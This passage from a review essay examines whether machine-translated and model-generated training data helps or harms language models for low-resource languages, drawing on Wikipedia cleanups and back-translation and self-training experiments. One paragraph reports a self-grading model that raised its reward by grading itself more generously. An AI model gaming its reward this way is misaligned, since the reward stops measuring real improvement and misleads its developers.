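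Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, but its Wikipedia has closed. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* reproduces a Wikimedia Language Committee member's explanation from 12 September 2025. Only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible, and contributors had repeatedly added nonsense from machine translators, first experimental Greenlandic ones and later tools such as Google Translate. The only active administrator, who had studied Greenlandic academically, spent time finding and deleting this text. The committee decided that the edition risked harming the language and moved what remained to the Incubator, where Wikimedia keeps trial editions.

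Although supporters argued that some data is better than none, the committee preferred no Greenlandic edition to an unreliable one. It was concerned that the articles misrepresented the language, but it cited no evidence about their effect on models. The machine translations were only part of the problem, because the edition had almost no Greenlandic editors to begin with. A larger community could have corrected the bad articles or written better ones. Closing the edition does not remove copies that developers have already put into training sets.

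The Swahili edition of Wikipedia is still open but depends heavily on automatic tools. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026), which compares how Wikipedia editions present the same subjects, examined how 889 articles were produced. It flagged an article if someone had created it with Wikipedia's own translation tool, or if accounts with names ending in "bot" had created it or made up most of its recent editors. It flagged 44 of the 106 Swahili articles (41.5%), compared with 15% in Hindi and no more than 7% in most European languages.

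These flags show how an article was made, not how good it is, since an editor may thoroughly correct a machine draft. The check would also miss text pasted in from Google Translate, which was one of the main problems in Greenlandic.

Larger Wikipedia communities have been able to set rules on AI use. *"AI" translations are ruining Wikipedia* (Holwerda, 2026) quotes a 404 Media report that editors had restricted several contributors paid to translate articles with AI, after finding that the translations introduced errors. In the same month, March 2026, English Wikipedia banned using language models to write or rewrite articles, although it still allows machine translation from other editions. Rules like these need people to enforce them, and the Greenlandic Wikipedia had only one person to do so.

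### What low-quality articles do to a model

Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, come closest to measuring the harm. They cleaned every Wikipedia except the English one by deleting text in the wrong script and removing duplicate and near-duplicate articles. This removed 29% of all articles. The Yoruba edition lost almost 60% of its articles to exact duplicates alone, many of them containing only the word for "Reference". Bots had written an estimated 99% of the edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, and the near-duplicate filter removed 80% of its 6.1 million articles.

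Tatariya and colleagues sorted the editions into four levels by how much text survived the cleaning, and the editions of 113 languages with very little data reached the top level. Swedish has far more resources, but its edition was in the third level because of its many bot-written articles. An edition's quality seems to depend more on how well people look after it than on how large the language is.

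The researchers then trained pairs of small models in 50 languages, one on the full edition and one on the cleaned edition, and tested how well each identified a sentence's topic. In most languages the two scored within 0.05 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the second had less text. Models trained on an equally small random selection of articles did worse on average, so the deleted articles had contributed little.

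Cebuano and Acehnese stood out. With the cleaned text, the Cebuano model improved by 12%, while the model for Acehnese, a language from Indonesia, dropped by 0.12. The Acehnese edition has only about 13,000 articles, and the near-duplicate filter removed 54% of them. For a model that starts with no knowledge of the language, repetitive text was apparently better than so little text.

The Acehnese result reversed when Tatariya and colleagues started from XLM-R, a model already trained on about 100 other languages, and the cleaned text raised the score by 0.08. This comparison is closer to current practice, because developers now usually adapt an existing model instead of training one from scratch. The result suggests that bad text harms a small language more as the starting model improves, although cleaning made little difference when the researchers trained a single new model on 100 editions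 together.

These experiments support the critics on repetitive bot articles, but they provide little evidence about machine translation. The filters detect wrong scripts and repetition, and a mistranslated article with ordinary spelling and unique sentences would pass both. Tatariya and colleagues say that such articles are hard to find without people who know the language. They also tested models only on classifying sentences and answering questions about a text, so they did not measure how well the models write.

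## The case that the result depends on human text and outside checks

Training on GPT-4o's translations improved translation systems for Georgian, while training on bot-written Wikipedia articles held back a model for Cebuano. A third group of researchers, mostly theorists, attributes such differences to what training includes besides the model's own output. A model trained only on its own output can at best stay as good as it was. It can improve if training also draws on human text, a better-informed teacher or a reliable check.

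### Why a model learns nothing new from its own output

The argument rests on a theorem called the data-processing inequality: processing data cannot add information about whatever the data came from. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply it to self-training. Let X stand for the facts of a language and Zₜ for the model after t rounds of training. I(X; Zₜ) is the amount of information, in bits, that the model contains about the language. If each model trains only on text from the one before, then

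I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ)

The next model can contain as much information about the language as the last one, or less, but never more.

Suppose a model trained on too little Swahili writes "a new book" correctly as *kitabu kipya* half the time and incorrectly as *kitabu mpya* the other half. If it writes the phrase a thousand times, about 500 will be right. Training on those sentences won't teach it which form is correct, and neither would training on a million more. If by chance 520 of the thousand have *mpya*, the next model will use the wrong form slightly more often than the right one, and over many rounds the right one may disappear.

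Now suppose a Swahili speaker deletes every sentence with *mpya*. The speaker has written nothing, but the next model is trained only on sentences with *kipya* and learns the correct form. Because the two forms were equally likely, the speaker's choice adds one bit of information. Selection by someone who knows the language therefore adds information, even though the model's own generation does not.

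An accept-or-reject verdict gives at most one bit of information, and further verdicts on *kitabu kipya* ("new book") would add none. A speaker with only an hour should therefore check varied sentences instead of many similar ones. Selecting from the model's output also can't supply forms the model never produces. If the model always wrote the incorrect *kitabu mpya*, the speaker would have no correct sentences to keep.

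Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, measured how much an outside check can improve a model's results. They trained a small model to compute the eigenvalues of a matrix, a task they chose because its answers are easy to grade. The model's first answer was within 1% of the truth 20.2% of the time. When it produced 50 candidates and the researchers picked the best by comparing them with the truth, the figure rose to 60.4%. When the model instead picked the candidate to which it assigned the highest probability, the figure was 19.2%, so it often produced a correct answer but failed to select it.

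Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, object that the inequality assumes a learner with unlimited computing power, which could work out every consequence of its data at once. Real models can't, so they can gain usable information from further computation. The paper's example is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play with only the rules of its games and no human data.

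Something similar may happen with language. A model may have read enough Swahili to learn the agreement rule but still apply it unreliably, and practice on its own output could help. That would fit the finding by Anikina and colleagues that the best recipes had the model discard its own bad examples. But self-training can't fill gaps in vocabulary, because a Hitu word that the model has never read can't be worked out from what it already contains, as a winning chess move can be from the rules.

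### Where new information can come from

Human text in the language is the most direct source. Back-translation uses it by keeping a human sentence as the training target, which *Back-Translation Still Matters* (Bathla, Singla and Singla, 2026) calls "anchoring".

A teacher model is another source of new information, as long as it has learned something the student has not. GPT-4o's Georgian sentences were new information for the much smaller systems that trained on them, even though no person wrote them. Text translated from another language can also help. English articles translated into Khmer can teach a model chemistry, but they contain little evidence of how Khmer speakers would explain it, so the model can improve at tasks without becoming more fluent.

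The remaining source is a check by a speaker, a dictionary, a program or another model. Li and colleagues add a term for it:

I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; S | Zₜ)

S stands for the check's verdicts, and the last term is the information they add about the language beyond what the model already contains. The term shrinks to zero if the checker learns only from its own verdicts or from the model it is checking. Li and colleagues saw this happen when they repeatedly trained an AI judge on its own earlier verdicts. The judge accepted fewer answers each round until it rejected nearly all of them, although the answers had not changed.

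A model that grades its own answers can get worse with training. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), such a model could raise its reward either by answering better or by grading more generously. Its score on an instruction-following test fell by about 19 points over 400 training steps.

### What training on checked text does

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest theory of checked synthetic data. It covers linear regression, in which a model estimates a list of numbers, θ*, that relates inputs x to outputs y. The first estimate comes from a small set of real data. In each later round, the model generates data, a checker accepts or rejects each point, and a new model trains only on the accepted points.

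The checker has its own imperfect idea of the truth, centred on θ_c. It accepts a point if

|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

The checker accepts a point only if y is close to the checker's own prediction. The radius r sets how strict the checker is, σ_c allows for ordinary noise, and the distance between θ_c and θ* is the checker's bias. The model receives only a yes or no for each point, not θ_c itself.

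One round can make the model more accurate than its real data did. An estimate from a few examples has some random error because it depends on which examples were drawn. Rejecting implausible points reduces this error but pulls the estimate toward the checker's bias. The estimate improves overall when that bias is small and enough points pass. With an unbiased checker and many accepted points, the original squared error in each direction is multiplied by m², where m is less than 1.

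The model converges on θ_c, provided the number of accepted points keeps growing. Apart from sampling noise, its distance from θ_c shrinks by a constant factor, ρ, each round. If ρ were 0.8, about 11% of the distance would remain after ten rounds. With an unbiased checker, the model therefore converges on the truth. With a slightly biased one, it improves at first and then stalls or gets worse, and a strongly biased one makes it worse overall. A stricter checker speeds up convergence but doesn't change the point the model converges on.

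Yi and colleagues found similar patterns in two experiments with more complex models. In the first, an image generator started from 500 handwritten digits and retrained 40 times on the 10% of its output that a checker rated best. Its final image-quality score was 21.17 (lower is better), compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. With weaker checkers, progress stopped early or reversed. In the second, they trained a small language model for 15 rounds to summarise news. The model improved and then levelled off when they kept only the summaries closest to human-written ones, but it made no real progress without that filter.

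Both successes relied on a checker that had far more human data than the model started with. The best image checker had trained on 60,000 real digits, 120 times as many as the generator, and the news filter used a human summary of every article. A developer with that much human-written Hausa would train the model on it directly. The results are more likely to apply to Hausa when the checker is a person, since a Hausa speaker can judge sentences without a collection of text.

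### When the checker is weak

If repeated training moves a model toward whatever its checker accepts, the model's writing in a low-resource language will pick up the checker's faults. A checker whose Yoruba training data came mostly from translated web pages would tend to score Yoruba that reads like a translation higher. Each round would bring the model closer to that style, and its fluency could decline even as the checker's scores rose.

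Yi and colleagues' mathematics also assumes one correct answer, and they acknowledge that a single "true model" may not exist for natural language. Swahili has many dialects, and a checker that accepts only the standard one would remove the others. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) analyses this kind of loss. They had hospitals and banks in mind, each with access only to its own data, but the mathematics is general.

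In the paper's setting, each new model trains on the original data plus everything generated since. Without selection, this preserves most of the variation. By the formula the paper cites, adding 200 examples per round keeps about 99% of it on average. When a checker instead picks the examples closest to one ideal, variation shrinks toward zero, even though the original data is still in the training set. The paper proposes combining references from several institutions, which for Swahili might mean using checkers from several dialect areas.

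A weak generator also needs a better checker. Feng and colleagues prove this for a simple task with two possible labels and unlimited data. Let p be the share of generated labels that are wrong, φ the share of correct ones that the checker keeps, and ψ the share of wrong ones that it keeps. Training succeeds if

p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

Correct labels therefore have to outnumber wrong ones after filtering. If 20% of the labels are wrong, even a checker that picks at random meets this condition. If 70% are wrong, the checker has to keep correct labels at more than 2.3 times the rate of wrong ones, and if 90% are wrong, at more than nine times. Real text is rarely just right or wrong, so the threshold won't be this sharp, but the worse a model writes a language, the more selective the checker has to be.

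A stricter checker doesn't always solve the problem. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) shows, again for regression, that when a poor starting model varies its output little, the examples that pass tend to be ones it already handles well. For example, a model that can write only greetings in correct Fijian would end up training on greetings. Strict checking can also leave too few examples to learn from.

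### Objections from both sides

Supporters of synthetic data reply that even poor checks can be useful. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can approach perfect answers even if most of the outside answers it receives are wrong. Training takes about five times as many rounds when 10% of those outside answers are right as when 50% are. However, the proof assumes a quality check that is always correct. Such a check is possible for arithmetic, but no program can reliably check whether a Fijian sentence sounds natural.

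Practical results support the reply better. In *TranslatePsy-AfriSLM*, Gritta, Lambert and colleagues (2026) used automatic quality scores to choose training sentences from machine translations into 19 African languages. Compared with choosing at random, combining three scores raised chrF++ by 0.7% and MetricX, one of the three, by 9.6%. Choosing by MetricX alone raised MetricX by 13.3% but lowered chrF++ slightly. The filters helped, but part of the gain came from the model fitting the metric used to select its training data, as Yi and colleagues' theory would suggest.

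It also matters whether a check's mistakes are random or consistent. Li and colleagues had an AI judge assess 1,000 answers 16 times each, and it gave the same assessment every time for only 24% of them. Training with that judge still worked, because random mistakes tend to cancel out. Consistent mistakes add up, and they may be common in small languages. The models that Burkert and colleagues tested on hard grammar accepted ungrammatical sentences more often than they rejected grammatical ones.

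Critics reply that the languages with the greatest need are least likely to meet the conditions for success, because they have less text to anchor training, weaker teacher models and weaker automatic checkers. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) includes a case in which GPT-4o agreed less with people in some low-resource languages. Jarvis and colleagues add that the large collections of text known to be human-written belong mostly to AI companies and cover languages that are already well served. They want governments and universities to build such collections for other languages.

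The critics accept the information argument but doubt that small languages can meet its conditions. Those doubts are weaker where a stronger teacher model exists. De Gibert and colleagues removed less than 1% of GPT-4o's translations and still improved most of the systems they trained, so the teacher must have supplied most of the new information.

### Where the three views disagree

The theory identifies the conditions synthetic data needs to help, but only experiments can show how often those conditions hold in languages like Hausa or Khmer. The three views lead to different predictions on five points.

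| Point in dispute | Synthetic data repairs the gap | Synthetic data entrenches the gap | It depends on human text and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the training target is | Machine-written text is good enough when little else exists | Machine-written targets teach errors and a narrower language | Human targets add information, and a model's own text does not |
| What is transferred | Skills from English or a stronger model | Translation errors and a narrow range of subjects | Only what the source has and the student lacks |
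| Whether losses compound | One round of training already brings gains | Each generation loses more, and small languages suffer first | Losses compound unless new information keeps arriving |
| Whether variation survives | A tool for the standard language is better than none | Dialects and rare forms disappear first | It survives if the human text and the checkers cover it |
| Whether checks work | Imperfect filters already help | Filters are least reliable in small languages and may delete real usage | They help until the model reaches the checker's limits |

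## Translation: training toward human sentences or toward the model's own

Self-training and back-translation both start from monolingual text, which is text in one language without a translation, and have the model write the missing translation. They then train on the resulting pairs in opposite directions, which makes translation a good test of whether the training target matters.

### The two losses side by side

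A model's loss on a training example measures how badly it predicted the target text, and training adjusts the model to lower that number. Let m be a sentence that a person wrote and m̂ the model's translation of it into the other language. The term p(m̂ | m) is the probability the model assigns to m̂ after reading m. The two losses are

Self-training: −log p(m̂ | m)

Back-translation: −log p(m | m̂)

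Both kinds of training use the same pair of sentences and differ only in which one the model has to predict. Continued pretraining on the human sentence m alone has the loss −log p(m), so the model learns to predict human text but doesn't practice translating.

Suppose the model translates the Swahili sentence *Mtoto anasoma kitabu kipya* ("The child is reading a new book") as "Child reads new book". Self-training uses that translation as the target for the Swahili sentence, so the model becomes more likely to leave out English articles. Back-translation uses "Child reads new book" as the input and trains the model to produce the original Swahili sentence, which a person wrote.

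In self-training for English-to-Swahili translation, the model produces the Swahili sentences it is then trained on. Suppose it gives the incorrect *kitabu mpya* a 60% probability and the correct *kitabu kipya* 40%. Developers often sample translations at a low temperature, which favours likely words. At a temperature of 0.3, *mpya* would appear in about 79% of the training examples of this phrase. A model that learned those proportions would write *mpya* nearly every time in the next round.

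The weak point of back-translation is its input. Clumsy English does little harm, because the model doesn't learn to write it. But if the model had translated the Swahili as "The child is happy", the English would leave out the book, and the example would train the model to ignore its input.

Back-translation predates large language models. Sennrich and colleagues introduced it to neural translation in 2016, and Bathla and colleagues trace what followed. In 2018, Edunov and colleagues compared ways of producing the synthetic input. Beam search, which tracks several candidate translations and keeps the most probable, worked better than random sampling when there were only 80,000 human-translated pairs, but worse when there was plenty of data. Hoang and colleagues repeated the process that year, using each improved model to translate the text again, and found that the gains shrank after the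 first extra round.

Niu and colleagues, also in 2018, came closest to comparing human and synthetic targets. They trained models to translate Tagalog and Swahili to and from English, and three of the four directions improved when they removed the examples with synthetic targets. Junxian He and colleagues reported in 2020 that self-training could also improve translation when human-translated pairs were scarce. Much of the benefit came from random noise applied to the model during training, which pushed it to translate similar sentences in similar ways.

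### A controlled test in Odia and Swahili

These early systems learned translation from scratch, usually with tens of thousands of translated pairs. Bathla and colleagues tested whether the target still matters for a model already trained on a great deal of text. They used Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, with 1,000 translated pairs and 40,000 monolingual sentences in each language. Their two main languages were Swahili and Odia, an Indian language with its own script.

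In their version of back-translation, the model took one training step on the translated pairs and four on back-translated sentences, then switched direction. It translated each batch of sentences just before training on it, so the inputs improved as the model did. In each of three rounds of self-training, the model translated all 40,000 sentences and then trained on the results.

The table shows chrF++ scores for translation from English. The in-domain tests use 2,000 unseen sentences from the same source as the translated pairs, and Flores-200 is a separate, human-translated test.

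| Training | Odia, in-domain | Odia, Flores-200 | Swahili, in-domain | Swahili, Flores-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.18 | 4.95 | 36.77 | 38.86 |
| Self-training | 0.54 | 1.08 | 32.64 | 35.09 |
| 1,000 pairs | 25.13 | 18.03 | 39.10 | 37.97 |
| Continued pretraining, then 1,000 pairs | 34.17 | 20.43 | 39.27 | 36.95 |
| 10,000 pairs | 40.91 | 21.73 | 45.27 | 40.56 |
| Back-translation (sampling) with 1,000 pairs | 41.32 | 22.25 | 47.17 | 43.17 |
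| Back-translation (beam search) with 1,000 pairs | 45.36 | 24.79 | 49.13 | 45.79 |

The original model could barely write Odia, and training it on its own output made this worse. After self-training, 99% of its attempted Odia translations contained no Odia script. Most were in English, and 22% copied the source sentence. In Swahili, which the original model wrote passably, the output stayed in the right language, but scores fell by about four points.

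The comparison in the table favors back-translation, which also used 1,000 translated pairs, while self-training used none. Without any pairs, back-translation scored 19.39 on the in-domain Odia test, still far above the 0.54 for self-training. Adding 100 pairs raised its score to 36.23, well above the score for 1,000 pairs alone.

A larger problem is that Gemini translated much of the "human" Odia from English, according to the documentation of the main Odia collection. The in-domain Odia scores therefore show that text from a much stronger model makes a better target than the small model's own text. Training on such text is closer to distillation than to learning from people. On Flores-200, the lead of back-translation with beam search over continued pretraining shrinks from 11.2 points to 4.4.

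The Swahili results are cleaner evidence for training toward human sentences. The translated pairs came from a news collection and the additional monolingual text from the web. Back-translation with beam search scored 9.9 points higher than continued pretraining in-domain and 8.8 points higher on Flores-200. However, nobody checked that people had written all the web text. Thompson and colleagues' findings on machine-translated web pages suggest that some of it may be synthetic, and back-translation would train a model to imitate that text just as closely as human writing.

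When Bathla and colleagues used monolingual Odia from the web or from a different collection, the in-domain score still rose from 25.13 to between 32.64 and 37.83. In Assamese, web text added only two to three points, while text from the same collection as the translated pairs added eight.

Doubling the monolingual text to 80,000 sentences per language added only about 1.5 points in Odia. Increasing the translated pairs from 1,000 to 10,000, with 40,000 monolingual sentences, added about five points. Monolingual text was therefore a good substitute for translations when there were very few, but more translations still helped.

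Back-translation also teaches a model the kind of language in the text. The Sanskrit material came from a collection of classical works, and back-translation raised the in-domain score from 14.57 to 18.09. But on Flores-200, the model scored 10.64, down from 15.82 before any training. Training on the 1,000 classical pairs alone had already caused this drop, and adding more classical sentences barely reduced it.

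### When the target is English

For translation into English, the human English sentence is the target and the model has to write the Odia or Swahili input, so the method depends on a skill the model lacks. The next table shows chrF++ scores for translation into English.

| Training | Odia, in-domain | Odia, Flores-200 | Swahili, in-domain | Swahili, Flores-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs | 46.58 | 37.41 | 46.13 | 46.06 |
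| Continued pretraining, then 1,000 pairs | 54.59 | 41.40 | 49.07 | 48.66 |
| Back-translation (sampling) with 1,000 pairs | 55.19 | 34.92 | 48.68 | 47.36 |
| Back-translation (beam search) with 1,000 pairs | 61.30 | 43.10 | 51.07 | 50.64 |

Back-translation with sampling did worse than continued pretraining in three of the four tests. On Flores-200 in Odia, it did worse than the 1,000 pairs alone. On XCOMET, the other main metric, continued pretraining scored 2.4 to 12.3 points higher than sampled back-translation in all four tests. This is probably because the model's Odia was so poor that random sampling often destroyed the meaning of the sentence.

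Beam search repaired most of the damage. With it, back-translation came out ahead on every chrF++ score in the table, and continued pretraining led on XCOMET in only one test, by half a point. How a developer generates the synthetic side of the data can therefore matter as much as the choice of method, especially when the model has to write in a language it handles poorly.

Back-translation's better scores take much more computing. A back-translation run with beam search took about 72 hours on eight graphics processors, while a run of continued pretraining took about 12 hours on two, so back-translation used about 24 times as many processor-hours. A university group working on its own language might reasonably choose continued pretraining, particularly if it mainly needs translation into English.

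### What human judges and a natural comparison add

Bathla and colleagues also asked people to compare translations from English into Odia and Sanskrit. Three annotators for each language ranked three systems on 110 sentences without knowing which system had produced each translation. The table gives the average ranks, where 1 is best.

| System | Odia | Sanskrit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs | 2.46 | 2.27 |
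| 10,000 pairs | 1.84 | 1.94 |
| Back-translation (sampling) with 1,000 pairs | 1.70 | 1.79 |

All six annotators ranked back-translation best on average. This supports the claim that monolingual text can make up for a shortage of translated pairs, at least on sentences like those in training. The annotators did not compare back-translation with continued pretraining or self-training, so the evidence on those methods comes only from automatic scores. They also ranked overall quality, so the rankings don't show whether the translations were more fluent or just more accurate.

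A system for Kokborok, a language with about 1.5 million speakers, mostly in northeastern India, allows a natural comparison of human and machine targets. For *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok*, Nyalang and Debbarma (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash translate about 25,000 English sentences into Kokborok for roughly $7. They call the result back-translation, but Gemini wrote the Kokborok side, so it is forward translation for a system that translates into Kokborok.

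Nyalang and Debbarma trained Meta's NLLB on every pair in both directions, so the same pairs had human-written targets when the model translated into English and machine-generated targets when it translated into Kokborok. On a general test, adding these pairs to the training data raised the BLEU score by 5.65 points into English (from 32.91 to 38.56) but by only 1.90 points into Kokborok (from 13.35 to 15.25).

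That difference only loosely fits the case for human targets. Relative to the starting scores, the gains were similar, at 17% into English and 14% into Kokborok, and on a Bible test the relative gain was larger into Kokborok. The two directions also differed in more than their targets, because NLLB was already strong in English and had no Kokborok training. The machine-written targets still helped, as GPT-4o's did in Georgian, because Gemini could supply Kokborok that NLLB had not learned. The Llama model in the Odia test had only its own flawed output to learn from.

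### Back-translation in more than 2,000 languages

Alastruey and colleagues used back-translation on a far larger scale for Meta's 1,600-language translation system. They built the data in five steps:

1. They collected web pages and PDF documents from Common Crawl in more than 2,000 languages, with a limit of 50,000 documents per language in each collection.
2. A model split the documents into sentences and paragraphs, and simple rules divided any that were still too long.
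3. A language-identification program labelled each piece of text, and the pipeline discarded pieces with low confidence scores. The program was less confident about smaller languages, so the team used Bible translations to set a separate cut-off for each language.
4. NLLB translated text in the 200 languages it supports. A version of Llama 3, which the team had already trained on web text and on Bible translations in more than 1,700 languages, could translate the rest.
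5. An embedding model estimated whether the two sides of each pair meant the same thing. Simpler checks looked for endless repetition and for "translations" that only copied the source.

The team kept about 230 million of 400 million sentences. They also had models translate educational English pages into other languages, so the dataset contains some forward translation despite its name.

Alastruey and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with three cut-offs to see how strict the final filter should be, and tested it on an extended version of Flores. They grouped languages by how much translated text was available. They call a language low-resource if it has between 40,000 and 1 million translated documents, most of them single sentences. A language in the very-low group has between 1,000 and 40,000, which is at most about as much as a Bible and one other source.

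Adding back-translated data helped far more than choosing the right filtering cut-off. In translation from English into the very-low group, the average chrF++ score rose from 19.97 without this data to 23.60 with the loosest filter, 24.34 with the middle one and 24.08 with the strictest. The high-resource group gained less, going from 44.68 to 46.33 with the middle filter, so the gap between the two groups narrowed by 2.7 points. The experiment had no unfiltered version, so it can't show how much filtering contributed.

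They then varied the share of back-translated text in each training batch and filled the rest from the original training mix. The table shows average chrF++ scores.

| Share of back-translated data | From English: high | From English: low | From English: very low | Into English: low | Into English: very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.68 | 16.98 | 19.97 | 35.71 | 38.21 |
| 5% | 46.54 | 18.41 | 21.10 | 37.53 | 39.67 |
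| 10% | 46.67 | 18.84 | 21.30 | 37.83 | 40.05 |
| 20% | 46.93 | 19.25 | 21.13 | 38.31 | 41.11 |
| 50% | 47.41 | 20.13 | 20.72 | 38.95 | 40.82 |
| 75% | 47.73 | 21.16 | 21.16 | 39.31 | 39.88 |

The paper concludes that lower-resource languages do best when back-translated data makes up 10% or 20% of the mix. The figures support this only for the very-low-resource group. Low-resource languages, like high-resource ones, kept improving in both translation directions as the share rose to 75%, the highest tested.

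Even in the very-low group, the decline was mild. From English, the score peaked at 10% back-translation, dipped, and nearly returned to its peak at 75%. Into English, it peaked at 20% and then fell by about 1.2 points, but never below the score without back-translation. The scores may have fallen because the system translates from these languages less accurately, so a larger share of its output adds more mismatched sentence pairs. Repetition may also contribute, since there is less text to draw on.

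The very-low averages also leave out most of the languages in that group. The dataset includes about 1,300 of them, but no standard test of this kind covered more than 200 to 300 languages in total. The languages that were tested had attracted enough interest for someone to translate a test into them, and languages without that attention may also have worse web text.

### How well a model must already know the language

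The Odia result suggests that a model needs some minimum skill before it can learn from its own translations. In *CycleDistill*, Halder, Jayakumar and Dabre (2025) found what looks like the same limit. Their models translated sentences from Indian languages into English and then trained on those translations, for up to three rounds.

Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, gained about 20 chrF points in Bengali and Malayalam from the first round of training, reaching 61.1 and 60.2. Its Hindi score rose from 47.9 to 64.4. Later rounds added little. A Llama model also improved in Nepali, from 12.5 to 38.6 with the basic method. For Manipuri in the Meitei script, none of Llama, Gemma and GPT-4 could produce translations good enough to train on. Llama's score began at 16.9 and never exceeded 18.9.

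All these gains are in translation into English, which the models already wrote well. Self-training could teach them to use their knowledge of Hindi more reliably without having them write any Hindi. The results therefore don't conflict with the failure in Odia, and they offer little support for training a model on Odia or Khmer text it generated.

Some of the improvement may not reflect better translation. The Nepali score started below the Manipuri one, yet Nepali rose by at least 26 points while Manipuri hardly changed. Llama's pretraining data included some Nepali, so the model may have been able to translate the sentences but failed to return a clean translation. Gemma also got worse when its prompt included four example translations, falling from 39.9 to 14.5 in Malayalam. Halder and colleagues attribute this to the longer prompt. Both results would also make sense if the untrained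 models often failed to follow the format, a problem that self-training can fix without adding any knowledge of the language.

A model's starting score is therefore a poor predictor of whether self-training will work. In Bathla and colleagues' test, the small Llama model's score for translating Swahili into English fell from 44.26 to 38.32 after self-training, even though the target language was English. That model was much smaller than Gemma 2 9B, and the two studies used different tests and prompts, so their results don't establish a score above which self-training is safe.

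Self-training can also fail after it has begun to work. In a study by Halder and colleagues, one Llama model's Malayalam score rose from 22.8 to 46.2 over two rounds, then fell to 17.8 in the third. They report that a bad batch of synthetic translations can lower scores by 30 to 40 points, and that later rounds make the damage harder to undo unless someone supplies accurate data.

Back-translation also has a minimum requirement. In *Ensemble Self-Training for Unsupervised Machine Translation*, Aharon, Shaki and Kraus (2026) trained a small Llama model to translate between English and Polish using 100,000 Polish sentences and no translated pairs. They chose Polish as a stand-in for a low-resource language because the model handled it poorly. Ordinary back-translation often collapsed in one of two ways.

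In one kind of collapse, the model copied its input. If it repeats a Polish sentence instead of translating it, m̂ = m and the loss becomes −log p(m | m). The model can drive this close to zero by copying again, so training rewards copying instead of translating. In the other kind, the model produced the same output for every input. That output carried no information about the original sentence, so the model learned to ignore its input and produce plausible Polish unrelated to the English. Human targets do not prevent either failure, because the loss rewards recovering the human sentence whether or not the intermediate text is a translation.

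Aharon and colleagues avoided both by mixing in a few English and Polish sentences early in training, paired at random rather than as translations, to show the model which language to write. The model went back to copying if there were too few of these pairs and learned to ignore its input if there were too many, so they made up only 2% of the mix. The resulting systems were still poor, with average scores of 16.6 into Polish and 20.0 into English. A different small model that already knew French scored above 50 in both directions between French and English.

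They then had several models, each trained with a different third language, produce the translations together. This raised chrF by an average of 1.7 points from English and 0.67 into English, compared with further training of a single model. Pooling models can cancel some of their individual errors, but the small gains suggest that it does not make up for what none of them learned.

A few translated sentences seem to help more, as the first 100 pairs did in the Odia test. In Amharic, the same Llama model scored only 6.26 after training on 1,000 pairs, and back-translation raised its score to 10.27. The proportional gain is large, but the translations would still be of little use.

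Self-training into Swahili therefore requires a model that can already write Swahili, while back-translation into Swahili requires one that can read it well enough to preserve most of the meaning in English. Models generally learn to read a language before they learn to write it, so back-translation should be usable in more languages. A developer can also have a stronger model do the reading, as Vamvas and colleagues did for Romansh with Gemini.

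### Languages with almost nothing to back-translate

None of this helps a language that has no text to use as a target. Alastruey and colleagues report that many of the languages they wanted to support have no translated text except the Bible, and some lack even that. Some of these languages have monolingual web text, which makes back-translation possible. Where the Bible is the only source, a model can learn to read the language but may write it in an old-fashioned, formal style that no one uses in conversation.

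Searching for translations that already exist online adds little. Alastruey and colleagues looked for matching sentences in English web text and web text in other languages, and found about 100,000 pairs in some 60 languages. Adding these pairs raised the very-low group's average score by 0.2 points for translation from English and left it essentially unchanged for translation into English.

Transfer from related languages is more promising. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for translation, describes methods that use models for high-resource languages to train models for related low-resource ones. Alastruey and colleagues found that some languages with fewer than 1,000 translated documents scored surprisingly well, and they suspect that these languages closely resemble high-resource ones. Transfer is least useful for languages without high-resource relatives, and it could also pull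 a small language toward its relative's vocabulary and grammar.

Another approach starts from English sentences alone. In *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, Attia and Aji (2026) reward a model for translating English sentences into another language and recovering them when it translates back, but this gives the model no new examples of how people write that language.

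The remaining option is to pay people to write. Alastruey and colleagues commissioned a training set of 605 paragraphs, or about 2,200 sentences, and had professionals translate it into 109 low-resource languages. Writers wrote the paragraphs in five languages to cover five subject areas and 61 grammatical features, with notes on context. Without such notes, a translator may have to guess, for example, how many people an English "you" addresses or how formal to be.

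The team first translated the paragraphs into eight widely spoken languages, including Spanish, Hindi and Swahili, because the most fluent speakers of a small language often don't know English. Younger people who move to cities may speak English well but have a weaker command of their parents' language. Older speakers are more likely to be fluent in a national language such as Spanish and can translate from that instead.

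About 2,200 sentences are far too few to teach a model to write a language well, but they may be enough to teach it to translate the language into English reasonably well. The model can then back-translate whatever else speakers have written. If a language has no other writing, back-translation has to wait until its speakers produce more text.

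## Translated and teacher-written text: gains in knowledge, losses in fluency

A developer who can't find enough human text for back-translation can train on machine translations of English documents or on examples from a teacher model. This text can contain knowledge that nobody has published in the language, but the model also learns to write like the system that produced the text.

### Pretraining on translated text

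Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Synthetic Data Improve Multilingual Language Model Pretraining?*, compared machine-translated and human-written text by training small models from scratch. Each model had 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on one kind of text in one language: Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Turkish, Chinese or Swahili. The Swahili models were trained on 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the others on 20 billion.

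The web text came from MADLAD-400, which has a raw version and a version cleaned with handwritten rules. The synthetic text came from Cosmopedia, a set of model-written English documents full of general knowledge, which NLLB translated into each language.

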